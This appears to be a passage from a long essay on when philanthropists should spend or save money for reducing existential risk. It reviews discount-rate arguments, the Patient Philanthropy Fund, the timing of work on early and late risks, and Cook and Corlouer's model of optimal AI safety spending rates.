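For an institution, he leaves out the last row and adds the others up to between 0.5% and 2.3% a year, but the upper ends of the rows add up to about 3.75%. His total seems to use 1.78% for AI, from older expert surveys, instead of the 3% he took from a forecasting site. For a fund with an η of 1, that difference alone would raise the recommended spending rate by more than half.

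The figure for seizure comes from stock market records. Of 23 major countries since 1900, two (Russia and China) took investors' assets nationwide, both after communist revolutions. The evidence for the 0.5% figure for institutions is weaker, as it comes from what Trammell called "a cursory look" at old foundations and from an estimate that nations cease to exist at about the same rate. A fund with a 0.5% yearly chance of failure has a 61% chance of lasting a century but only a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years.

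Even after allowing for the risk of failure, money invested for a century grows 80-fold on average, which is the 131-fold growth multiplied by the 61% chance that the plan survives. Individuals are in a much worse position, because surveys of effective altruists suggest that around 10% a year stop giving. Someone who earns 5% a year while running that risk can expect the amount given to charity to shrink by about 5.5% a year. They would do better to give now or hand the money to a fund that will still give it away if they lose interest. Dickens suggests that large donors spread their money over several independent funds, so that no single change of heart or revolution can take all of it.

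Dickens considers changes in giving opportunities the most important item, but doesn't know whether their effect is positive or negative. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in 2012 that its most cost-effective charity saved the equivalent of a life for about $2,070. By 2019 the figure for its best charity had fallen to $443 after adjusting for inflation, or by about 20% a year. A donor who waited would have gained far more from this fall than from the stock market. But forecasters expected almost no further fall by 2031, and some of the improvement may only reflect changes in how GiveWell made its estimates. In less studied fields, Dickens thought donors might learn enough to improve their giving by 10% a year, or might lose opportunities just as fast.

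*Reverse-engineering the philanthropic discount rate*, his follow-up, starts from the rate ordinary investors appear to use and adjusts it for the ways donors differ from them. This replaces some guesses with market data, but markets don't price the chance to reduce existential risk, so the method can't settle the most important item.

### Is this the most influential time?

MacAskill sets interest rates aside in his argument for waiting. He calls a time influential if a given amount of resources, spent directly at that time, can do a lot of good on average. If a later time is more influential than the present, a donor can save money for people alive then to spend.

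He gives two reasons to expect this. If humanity settles even 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, there could be a trillion trillion future people. Someone who reasons as if they were picked at random from all these people should put their chance of being among the million most influential at one in a million trillion. He also argues that influence has been rising. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing of how vast the future might be, had little idea how to affect it, and held moral views that most people now find appalling. If later generations have kept gaining influence as they learned more, the trend will probably continue.

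Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that the calculation assumes a huge future population, but people who call this a decisive time mostly mean that humanity might not survive it. If we knew that trillions of trillions of people would live after us, trying to prevent extinction this century would be pointless.

Allowing for extinction makes this chance much higher. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people of the present generation are the last, the chance that a random person is among the million most influential people still to come is at least 10% of one in 7,700, or one in 77,000. That is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's figure. The correct method is to calculate the chance for each possible size of the future population and then average those chances, rather than divide by the average population size, which Mogensen warns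 is a mistake. Small populations contribute most to the average chance.

One in 77,000 is still small, but it is only a starting point, before considering evidence such as the existence of nuclear weapons. Someone with a fortune to spend on existential risk is also hardly a random draw from the people now alive.

Mogensen points out that the historical trend gives no reason to prefer investing if the value of direct spending and the value of investing have risen at the same pace. People in 1600 had few good ways to shape the far future directly, and probably few good ways to invest for it either. He also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending.

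A donor can choose between giving now and giving later without settling whether this is the most influential time in history. At a 5% return, giving now beats waiting fifty years if a dollar does more than about 11 times as much good today as it will then, even if some distant century turns out to matter more than either date. If the best time is a thousand years away, investing is a poor way to reach it, because the fund has only a 0.7% chance of lasting that long.

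### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Sjir Hoeijmakers studied these questions at Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to promise part of their profits to charity. His research led to a fund that opened in 2021 with $1 million from its first supporters. According to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page, the fund now has about $3.25 million invested. It is meant to hold the money for years, decades or centuries, until an exceptional opportunity to safeguard humanity's future appears. Hoeijmakers and Trammell sit on the committee that decides its grants.

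Until then the fund makes one small grant a year to keep its staff and committee in practice. In September 2025 it gave $5,393 to METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. The grants for 2024 and 2023 were $2,600 and $2,000. The METR grant is less than 0.2% of the current balance, so the fund spends even more slowly than the donor in the numerical example.

Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, no longer recommends the fund, though it still accepts donations for it. It now recommends only charities backed by evaluators that it has examined and chosen to rely on.

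The fund is to become independent after ten years, or sooner if it reaches $100 million. At its launch, Hoeijmakers said the ten-year route would also require at least $10 million. Growing at 5% a year, the present balance would take about 23 years to reach $10 million, so the fund needs several million dollars in new donations by 2031.

Deciding when to spend such a fund is harder than growing it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people asked Trammell whether this was the kind of crisis patient donors should wait for. He thought it unlikely, because most of the damage would come within a few years, and governments and impatient donors were happy to pay to address it. By this standard, patient donors should look for dangers that others are neglecting.

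### If AI arrives within a few years

Most of the arguments for giving later consider periods of decades or centuries. MacAskill has since told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by an intelligence explosion (a very rapid rise in AI capabilities). A donor who agrees would need to check whether each premise still holds over such a short period.

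An impartial donor who invests for only five years gains very little from other people's impatience. Someone with a pure time preference of 2% a year values a benefit five years away only about 9% less than the donor does.

Ordinary returns don't add much either. Suppose there is an even chance that the decisive period comes within five years, and that money can't reduce risk afterwards. In five years $1 million grows to $1.28 million, but half the time it arrives too late, so on average it does as much good as $640,000 spent today. If donors also learn fast enough to do 10% more good per dollar each year, a rate Dickens thought merely possible, the average rises to $1.03 million. Allowing for a 0.5% annual chance that the fund itself fails brings it back to about $1 million, so waiting only breaks even.

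The Ramsey formula also favors spending faster. An even chance of AGI within five years is equivalent to a chance of about 13% a year. With an η of 1, a donor who had been spending 0.5% of their money a year should now spend more than 13%. In 2020, Dickens put the annual chance of AGI at 3% at most, because forecasters then expected it around 2043.

MacAskill rejects the assumption that money becomes useless. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 podcast about research still at an early stage, he and Tom Davidson argue that donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion. They think investments could plausibly return 10 to 100 times the amount invested, and that markets have not priced this in. AI workers could fill the jobs that charities now struggle to hire for. Donors could use them to speed up defences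 against pandemics, research on how AI systems work inside, and neglected subjects such as population ethics. Large institutions adapt slowly, so donors who act quickly might for a while achieve far more than usual with the same money.

This is still the patient argument, but it places the influential time in the next few years rather than in some distant century. According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill's draft suggests that a large donor might give away 5% of the present philanthropic budget by the end of 2029. Manifund, which runs a platform for funding charitable projects, instead puts the figure at 30% to 50%. It expects charitable funding to grow faster than AI investments, and notes that future donors who believe in rapid AI progress mostly own AI assets already.

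In a passage that Denkenberger quotes under *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that by the time of the explosion, people will either be dead or have already lost, or they will be winning and have plenty of money, with the points of greatest leverage gone. He does accept some saving as a hedge against different possible futures.

If invested money grows 30-fold but has only a one-in-three chance of being usable in time, waiting does more good as long as a dollar then does more than a tenth as much good as a dollar today. But the return and the good a dollar does are unlikely to be independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an even chance of a boom in which the fund grows 100-fold and each dollar does 1/200 as much good as now, because every other donor is rich too. Without a boom, the fund doesn't grow and a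 dollar does as much good as now. On average, a dollar saved then does 0.75 times as much good as a dollar spent today. Multiplying the average return by the average good per dollar would wrongly give about 25. An estimate that money will grow 10 to 100 times is therefore of little use to donors unless they also know how much good a dollar does when returns are that high.

MacAskill's position is more attractive to donors who expect humanity to survive and care mainly about how good the future will be. It may be clearer during the intelligence explosion which decisions will shape the long run, and these donors worry less that a catastrophe will happen before they give. For donors who worry mainly that AI will kill everyone, the main problem with waiting is that their money could come too late to help prevent it.

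### Who would still own the money?

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, give reasons to think that savings could matter even more after AI can do all human work. Today, new machines lose value when there are too few workers to use them, so when rich people save more, they push down the return on capital and raise wages. If robots can do the work, extra saving no longer lowers returns or raises wages in this way. Without strong redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were wealthiest at the transition and went on to save the most.

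A foundation that reinvests 99.8% of its money each year saves about as well as any institution could, but it may not hold the right assets. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and *Capital in the 22nd Century* suggests that much AI wealth will go to investors who can buy into such firms. The Patient Philanthropy Fund invests in a low-fee index fund, and Founders Pledge has said that private investments become practical at about $10 million.

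The larger doubt is whether governments will respect property rights. Trammell and Patel argue that a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality becoming extreme. A donor who saves for that world is betting that governments will leave large fortunes alone just when they have the strongest reason to tax them. In the discussion under the 2025 essay, Bouchard gave a chance of about 100% that even countries like Britain would outlaw patient foundations that tried to accumulate so much wealth. That is overconfident, but Dickens's figure of 0.05% a year is no better a guide, because it comes from a century in which people did nearly all the work and governments depended on taxing them.

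*Dos Capital* argues that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated and sometimes absurd assumptions. A donor who buys shares in 2026 to give later assumes that their claim on those shares will still be enforceable after AI has taken over most of the economy. If AI systems escape human control, it probably won't be, and a donor who was saving to reduce that risk would lose the money in the scenario it was meant to address.

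MacAskill and Davidson propose giving the money irrevocably to independent foundations with binding constitutions. This would protect it if the donor had second thoughts, but not from governments or hostile AI. They also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill's main worry about his own argument is that people may learn to give large sums well only by making grants and seeing what happens, which takes time however much thinking AI can do. If so, even a donor who plans to spend most of the money during the explosion needs to practise before it starts, probably on grants much larger than $5,393.

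## Which work has to start early and which can wait?

The best time to spend depends on what the money buys. Training a researcher in 2026 can give a field decades of that person's work, while a detailed plan for a distant threat may be out of date before anyone uses it. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) gives five considerations: nearsightedness, course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth. The paper is about when people should work, but it also applies to spending because most of the money pays for people's time.

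### Nearsightedness

The only consideration that favours waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the less people know about its form, how likely it is and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learns that another risk mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. She would have achieved more by starting later.

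In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) concludes that Britain had prepared for the wrong one. Its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was designed for influenza, and the government virtually abandoned it when a coronavirus arrived.

Hallett blames poor planning more than bad luck. Britain also lacked a system for testing and contact tracing that it could expand quickly, which would have been useful against many diseases. Difficulty foreseeing threats reduces the value of general capacity like this less than that of a plan for one threat. Ord says the same of money, political influence and supporters.

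### What gains from an early start

Course setting means finding out that work is heading in the wrong direction and redirecting it. If ministers had widened the influenza plan in 2012, Britain would have had about eight years of broader preparation before COVID-19. Widening it in 2019 would have taken reviewers about as much work but given Britain only one year.

Self-improvement means lasting gains in skill or efficiency that take little to maintain. Astronomers made such a gain in February 2026, when they used the James Webb Space Telescope to observe 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across that was too faint for any telescope on the ground. To fix its position they needed background stars in the same picture, and only two dates that year offered enough of them. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that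 a simple correction works with fewer stars, perhaps just one, so astronomers can schedule such observations much more freely. New telescopes will soon find many more small asteroids, and the earlier astronomers have the method, the more of these it can help them check.

Growth means using work now to get more work later. Investing money does this slowly, while recruitment can add more than 10% a year until most of the easily interested people have joined. Ord thinks one early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later.

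AI governance, the study of how societies should manage AI, grew quickly in this way. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found the field and Ord didn't know what "AI governance" meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Donors can't count on such growth. ALLFED's first few million dollars, for example, failed to attract the rest. Ord also warns that growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

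Serial depth is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. In 2025, the asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon in December 2032, which would throw out debris that could endanger satellites and astronauts. *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to prevent this. In one plan, a probe launches in December 2028 and flies past the asteroid six months later. Engineers use what it finds to adjust a second spacecraft, which launches in April 2030 and breaks up the asteroid in August 2032. Such spacecraft typically take three to five years to build, so work had to begin by the end of 2025, even though they would probably not be needed.

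Waiting until June 2028, when ground-based telescopes could see the asteroid again, would have ruled out some of the missions. Barbee and colleagues suggested starting early but planning points at which to stop, or designing spacecraft that could be used for another purpose. They expected the Webb observations of February 2026 to change the estimated odds of an impact but not to settle whether it would happen. The observations instead showed that the asteroid will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, so a programme begun in late 2025 could have stopped after a few months. When a threat is uncertain and the response has many steps, a donor can fund the first step and any work that would show whether to continue.

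### Ord's order of work

Ord concluded that people should do more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and leave more of the research on specific risks for later. He guessed, without data for either figure, that research on specific risks might have less than a tenth of the value if done early, while early work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much as the same work done later.

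If the tenfold loss is right, it matters more than investment returns. Money invested at 5% grows 4.3-fold in thirty years, so saving it for specific research would do more than forty times as much good as buying that research today. Higher wages and the chance of losing the money would reduce this figure, but probably not enough to reverse the conclusion. Serial depth is a reason to start early, but Ord was less sure of it than of his other considerations, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

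He makes exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, earns academic respect or helps a movement raise money. A commenter under Ord's essay defends early research more strongly, arguing that a movement that only talks about research will attract "people who like to talk about research". Doing some research also teaches things that planning would not.

The schedule also depended on AI being far away. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. In *Broad Timelines* he puts his own median for transformative AI (AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong) at 2038. In the 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says it is likely a decade away. The expected date has barely moved, but the decade he set aside for growth ended in 2024.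 Nearsightedness is now a much weaker reason to postpone AI safety research than when he wrote.

### When nobody knows the date

If the arrival date is known, diminishing returns are no reason to hurry, because whoever does the easy part first leaves the harder part to others.

Cotton-Barratt argued in 2015 that, other things equal, people should prefer earlier work and prefer to work on risks that might come early, because it is uncertain when a risk will arrive. If it arrives in ten years, only this decade's work can help, but if it arrives in forty, people will have three more decades to work on it, probably with more money and attention. If work has diminishing returns, an extra week of it does more good in the early case. Something unforeseen may also ruin long preparations before they pay off.

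He applies this to AI, calling it "soon" (S) if it arrives within twenty years of 2015 and "later" (L) if it arrives in the fifty years after that. The value of a little more work on S, compared with the same amount on L, is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

p is the probability of each case, and n accounts for nearsightedness by measuring how relevant today's work will turn out to be. r is the total work each case will have received by the time AI arrives. The formula divides by r because, under logarithmic returns, the next unit of work is worth one over the total.

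Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the three ratios. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By this measure, work on the less likely early case was about three times as valuable as work on the later case. But the result depends heavily on whom one asks, since combining the lowest answers gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153.

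Another version of the model assumes that work attracts more work. Effort on each case grows exponentially, so someone who raises the total done so far by 1% leaves it 1% higher for good. Under logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives, and the formula becomes

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

where h is the work people have already done. The median guess was that L had received three times as much as S, so the ratio is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, and the later case wins by half. Cotton-Barratt designed the two versions to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

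He also thought people would avoid the early case because they would look silly if AI didn't come. Since then, the average forecast of the time until AGI on the prediction site Metaculus has fallen from about fifty years to about five, within five years. If the two periods had been equally likely, his other medians would have given 15 in the first version and 3 in the second, both in favour of early-case work.

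### A risk with two arrival dates

Suppose a risk has a 20% chance of arriving in ten years and an 80% chance of arriving in forty. A field can do 10 units of work in the next decade, and work aimed at one case doesn't help in the other. If the risk arrives late, people will add W more units over the following thirty years. Returns are logarithmic, and each doubling of work helps equally in both cases.

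Write x for the units aimed at the early case. The best split makes the last unit equally valuable in both:

0.2/x = 0.8/(10 − x + W)

This gives x = 0.2 × (10 + W), so the early case should get 20% × (1 + W/10) of this decade's work, up to 100%.

| Work in years 11 to 40, relative to this decade's | Early case's share of this decade's work |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The same amount | 40% |
| Twice as much | 60% |
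| Three times as much | 80% |
| Four times as much or more | 100% |

The early case should get more than 20% of today's direct work if later people will do any work. If the field keeps working at a steady rate, W is 30 and the early case should get 8 of the 10 units. The late case then gets 2 + 30 = 32 units, four times as much as the early case, which is right because it is four times as likely. If the work grows by 5% a year, more than eight times as much work will be done in the later decades as in this one, and all of today's direct work should go to the early case.

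### Where the argument weakens

The example assumes that work on the early case is as useful as work on the late one. If each doubling of work helps the early case only a quarter as much as the late one, the share of work it should get, assuming steady work over time, drops from 80% to about 24%. If it helps less than roughly a fifth as much, that share falls below the early case's 20% probability.

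Sometimes there is too little time to do anything useful. In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt considers a task with a large, predictable part that has to be finished. If that part takes 12 units of work and the field can do only 10 in the decade, any work aimed at finishing within the decade is wasted. Barbee and colleagues similarly found that deflecting the asteroid 2024 YR4 already looked impractical in 2025, though breaking it up was still possible.

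Some early work on food would be useful. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, estimates that food made from natural gas could feed the present US population for more than five centuries. But if agriculture failed when grain stores were at their lowest, people might starve before the factories were ready. Richards recommends designing and testing the factories beforehand and keeping larger stocks of crops. Larger stocks would help even if the disaster came in a few years.

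Research can go out of date, which weakens the case for early work in general but usually strengthens the case for focusing on early risks. Work aimed at the late case has forty years to become outdated. If it keeps only half its value, and people later do as much work as is done this decade, the share for the early case rises from 40% to 60%. The donor may then do better to save the money meant for the late case than to spend it now on research that will lose its value.

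Work that prepares for AI arriving early can also become obsolete if the technology changes within the decade. Large language models did not exist nine years before *Broad Timelines* came out. Someone working in 2015 on the safety of AI they expected by 2025 would have had to guess what kind of system it would be, and could easily have guessed wrong.

### Growth against early risks

Ord's growth consideration and Cotton-Barratt's preference for early risks favor different work when growth takes more than ten years to produce benefits. For example, recruiting students who will lead a field in the 2050s helps a lot with late risks but not with early ones.

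Suppose each unit spent on growth now produces g units of work in time for the late case. The early case's best share is then 20% × (1 + W/(10g)). With steady work, Ord's guess of a tenfold multiplier lowers that share from 80% to 26%. Investing at 5% a year for thirty years gives a multiplier of 4.3 and a share of 34%.

In this example, the share of this decade's effort that goes to direct work on the early case never falls below 20%, however large the multiplier. A larger multiplier means that each unit spent on the late case produces more work, but it also means that the late case will have plenty of work, so the next unit there is worth less. With Ord's tenfold multiplier, the field should put about a quarter of this decade's effort into direct work on the early case and the rest into growth, with nothing yet for direct research that helps only in the late case.

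The division is less strict when growth brings results quickly. Someone who trains for two years can then work on the early case for eight, and move to the late case if the risk has not arrived by then. Cotton-Barratt favours a portfolio of separate efforts for the two cases over a single strategy for both. Even so, donors should look first for work that serves both, such as a testing system that works for several diseases.

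Transformative AI may now arrive soon enough that many slower projects fall between the two cases. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have any real effect, and that transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving first. The book therefore keeps about four fifths of its expected value. His median arrival date is 2038, so a project that pays off only in that year keeps half.

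Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* concludes that work to prevent an AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years. Ord thinks governments and academics should do more to prepare for an early arrival. He suspects that specialists in AI risk may already focus on it too much, but admits that nobody can see all of their work. If he is right, a donor funding those specialists should lean towards slower projects, even if they believe the world as a whole prepares too little for an early arrival.

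## How fast should money for AI safety be spent?

Unlike a plan for nuclear winter, AI safety work takes effect when AGI arrives, so finishing it a year sooner helps only if AGI arrives in the year gained. The formula for acceleration value still works if h is the chance that AGI arrives in that year. Suppose AGI brings a 10% chance of losing all of humanity's potential, and preparation would halve that chance. If a donor thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within seven years, with the same chance each year, the yearly chance is about 9%, and finishing a year sooner is worth about 0.5% of humanity's potential. If the donor gives a 50% chance within twenty years instead, the yearly chance is 3.4% and the gain is 0.17%.

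Unlike a pilot plant, however, AI safety research is never finished. Knowledge accumulates and goes out of date, and a field that spends too fast wastes money. A funder choosing a spending rate has to weigh these effects across all possible AGI arrival dates. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built the most detailed model of this choice and concluded that funders were spending too slowly.

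### Money, research and influence

The model has a single funder who controls all the philanthropic money meant for AI risk, which Cook and Corlouer put at $4 billion in 2022. Each year the funder spends some on research, spends some on influence, and invests the rest. Research covers technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI systems that the funder could deploy. Influence is the funder's say over how others build AGI, whether through personal contacts or through policy. With Cook's best guesses filled in, the three stocks change each year as follows:

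M′ = r × M − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

I′ = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

M, R and I are the stocks of money, research and influence, and x_R and x_I are the year's spending on research and influence. Money grows at the rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5% over about a decade.

The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 represent diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research that year, and doubling spending on influence produces only 15% more influence. A fixed budget therefore achieves much less if it is spent quickly. Spending $100 million on research in one year produces about 4 units of research, while spending $10 million a year for ten years produces about 20. The logarithmic curve in the food and industry studies depended only on total spending, so it had no penalty for spending quickly.

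Research loses 3% of its value each year, since work on today's systems may not apply to later ones. Influence loses 25% a year, enough to halve it in under three years, because the companies the funder knows may fall behind. The factor c is the amount of influence a dollar buys. Cook guessed that it had fallen to 60% of its 2015 level by 2022 and would eventually fall to 2%, as more people tried to steer AI. The term I^0.3 is included because existing influence makes new influence cheaper.

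Research and influence combine into preparedness, S, and the funder needs some of each. The chance that AGI goes well is then an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

S₀ is the level of preparedness at which AGI has an even chance of going well, and l sets how steeply the curve rises. In the medium-difficulty case, l is 0.10 and AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 10% chance of going well. One more unit of preparedness adds about 0.9 percentage points when the chance is 10%, 2.5 points when it is 50%, and less again above that.

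The funder doesn't know the arrival date, so the model uses a probability distribution, p(t), fitted to a forecaster's median and one other point, such as a 50% chance by 2040 and 75% by 2060. The funder tries to maximise

∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

This takes the chance of success if AGI arrives at time t, weights it by the probability that AGI arrives then, and adds up the results. It also applies a 2% annual discount rate to account for other catastrophes and anything else that would make the work useless, so success in 2100 counts 21% as much as success in 2022.

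A funder has to plan all the years together, because spending this year changes what every later year starts with. Cook and Corlouer do this with optimal control, the mathematics of steering a changing system towards a goal. The method values each stock at each date by how much one more unit of it would raise the chance of success. On the best schedule, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and the last dollar saved all add equally to that chance at any given date. Otherwise, the funder could do better by moving a dollar from one use to another. A computer then searches for a schedule that meets this condition from the starting stocks to the end of the period, when any money left over is worth nothing.

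### From 5% to 35% a year

The table shows the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much the best schedule raises the discounted chance of success compared with spending 4% a year indefinitely.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
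| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (2%) |

In the easy case, AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 25% chance of going well, and in the hard case a 4% chance. The spending rates are approximate. For the hard case with a median AGI arrival date of 2050, Cook and Corlouer give 5%, 6.5% and 9% in different places. They estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3% a year.

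These rates are less drastic than they look, because money in the model grows quickly. Growth averages about 14% a year from 2022 to 2030, so a funder who spends 12% a year still has slightly more in 2030 than at the start. One who spends 5% has about twice as much, and one who spends 35% has about a fifth left. A funder who spends exactly what the fund earns is spending much more than 4% a year, and the best schedule does only 5% to 15% better than that rule.

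If safety is hard, the funder should spend more slowly when AGI is probably decades away and faster when it is probably near. With decades left, the funder is on the flat lower part of the curve, where extra money helps little, so it makes sense to build up a fund large enough to get past it. If AGI is near, there is no time to do that. The gains in the hard row are small because even a much better schedule leaves the funder on the flat part.

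The percentages in brackets are relative gains. With Cook's default inputs, the best schedule gives a discounted chance of success of about 32%, so a 15% gain is about four percentage points. If the model is right, that would be a very large benefit from changing only when the same money is spent.

### Why richer funders should spend faster

The model's starting capital strongly affects both the chance of success and the best spending rate.

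| Starting capital | Discounted chance of success |
|---|---|
| $40 million | 4.4% |
| $400 million | 9.2% |
| $2 billion | 21.9% |
| $4 billion | 31.7% |
| $4.4 billion | 33.2% |
| $40 billion | 66.8% |

On these figures, going from $4 billion to $4.4 billion adds 1.5 percentage points, or about 38 in a million for each extra $1 million, compared with an average of about 70 in a million over the whole $4 billion. The inputs in the food study gave 1.7 in a million for AI safety, and its published ratios implied about 25. Cook and Corlouer's figure applies only if the outcome depends on what funders do, so someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will go well or badly regardless should halve it.

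The marginal dollar does less good as the budget grows, but its value falls more slowly here than under the logarithmic rule, where it is inversely proportional to the budget. Each doubling between $40 million and $400 million adds about 1.5 percentage points, while each doubling between $400 million and $4 billion adds almost 7.

The S-shaped curve explains why the best spending rate rises with wealth. A funder with $40 billion can afford to move quickly to the steep middle of the curve, where preparation does the most good, while one with $400 million can't get there soon and so saves to reach it later. The curve's effect also depends on how much research and influence exist at the start. Under the Ramsey formula, by contrast, a sole funder should spend the same share of its fund whatever the fund's size.

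A higher discount rate makes the funder spend sooner. Slower growth in the fund lowers the best spending rate, because the funder expects to be poorer later. But Cook and Corlouer found that the best rate was still higher than the rate at which funders were spending, even with growth of only 5% a year.

The growth assumption soon proved too optimistic. Cook and Corlouer derived it from an estimate that the money available to effective altruism had grown from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022. But $17 billion of the 2022 total belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed a few weeks after they published. Without his fortune, the money had grown by about 6% a year, close to their most pessimistic case. Their main model also leaves out the risk of such a loss, because its growth rate never turns negative.

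A funder might also get a warning that AGI is about to arrive, which Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm. If the funder can spend 10% of the remaining money in a final six months, the discounted chance of success rises by 36% in relative terms. If it can spend 20% over a final year, the chance rises by 56%. Cook and Corlouer were surprised that expecting a warning also makes the funder spend faster beforehand. Being able to spend money usefully at the last minute probably has much the same effect as starting with more capital, which helps the funder reach the steep part of the curve.

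### Saving when AGI is probably near

Cook and Corlouer find that a donor is only occasionally right to save for the case in which AGI comes late on the grounds that it will probably arrive too soon for anyone to make much difference. For saving to be right, the chance of success has to be very low now but rise steeply after an amount of preparation that the donor could reach within a few decades. The discount rate also has to be low, and influence must either stay affordable or not matter much.

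In the example, the median arrival date for AGI is 2030, but AGI would have had only a 0.1% chance of going well if it had arrived in 2022. At that level of preparedness, one more unit raises the chance by 0.01 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points in the middle of the curve, or 250 times as much. Early spending is therefore nearly worthless unless AGI comes late enough for the funder to reach the middle of the curve, so the funder plans for that case.

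Even with a median of 2050, the funder should spend fast if research can't replace influence and influence is quickly becoming more expensive or wearing off. A funder would have to act on this early, so Cook and Corlouer thought the possibility deserved more study.

### How far to trust the rates

The model has about 40 inputs. Cook chose the defaults and says he spent at least five minutes on each, and sometimes only five. In November 2022 he therefore let nearly all the inputs vary at once and looked for spending schedules that did well on average. The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best choice was about 8% before then and 6% afterwards.

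These rates are much lower than most of those in the table. One reason is that a funder who commits to 30% a year will have almost nothing left if AGI comes late, whereas the rates in the table can change every year. The simulation used few samples and allowed for last-minute spending. Even so, the 4% schedule that did poorly against the tailored schedules falls within the best range for a funder who is unsure of nearly everything and has to pick one rate. The case for spending 25% or more depends on being fairly confident that AGI is near.

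Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out safety research by anyone but the funder, such as universities and AI companies. This does no harm if outsiders do little, but if they do most of the work, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also treats AI's arrival date as fixed, though policies that slow AI development might delay it. It doesn't account for AI systems speeding up safety research, or for early grants creating better opportunities for later ones. And no method is guaranteed to solve the equations, so the computer sometimes returns a schedule that isn't the best.

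Critics found other problems after publication. One critic showed that the calculated value of last-minute spending depends on the unit of money. Cook gave last-minute research an exponent of 0.05 instead of the usual 0.3. With these exponents, $100 million of ordinary spending produces about three times as much research as the same amount of last-minute spending if money is measured in millions of dollars, but a hundred times as much if it is measured in dollars. The choice of unit shouldn't affect the result. This error makes the gains of 36% and 56% unreliable, but it doesn't affect the main results because they assume no warning.

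Other readers doubted that there were enough good projects to spend 10% or 20% of the capital on each year. The model assumes that more money always buys something useful, though with diminishing returns. In practice, a funder may run out of projects worth supporting, and very fast spending might give the field a reputation for waste. The model also assumes a single funder, which is doubtful because one funder's best spending rate depends on what the others spend, as in Trammell's models.

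### What is money worth after AGI?

Dickens had earlier built a much simpler model and got much lower rates. In that model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed. Everyone dies unless enough research has been funded by the time AGI arrives. If humanity survives, the funder can spend any remaining money on other good things.

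If the median arrival date for AGI is around 2050, the funder should spend at most about 3% of its capital a year. If the median is a century away, it should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. If the median is only a decade away, it should spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1% to 2% a year if AGI hasn't arrived. As in Cook and Corlouer's model, earlier arrival dates mean faster spending, but the highest rate here is 5%, which is the lowest in theirs.

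Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about the value of money after AGI. When Dickens gave leftover money no value in an earlier draft, the funder spent a far larger share each decade, sometimes all of it. The funder in Cook and Corlouer's model also has no use for money after AGI arrives. Cook guesses that this is the most likely outcome and thinks it supports faster giving. A funder who expects money to do a lot of good after AGI should spend at a rate closer to Dickens's lower ones.

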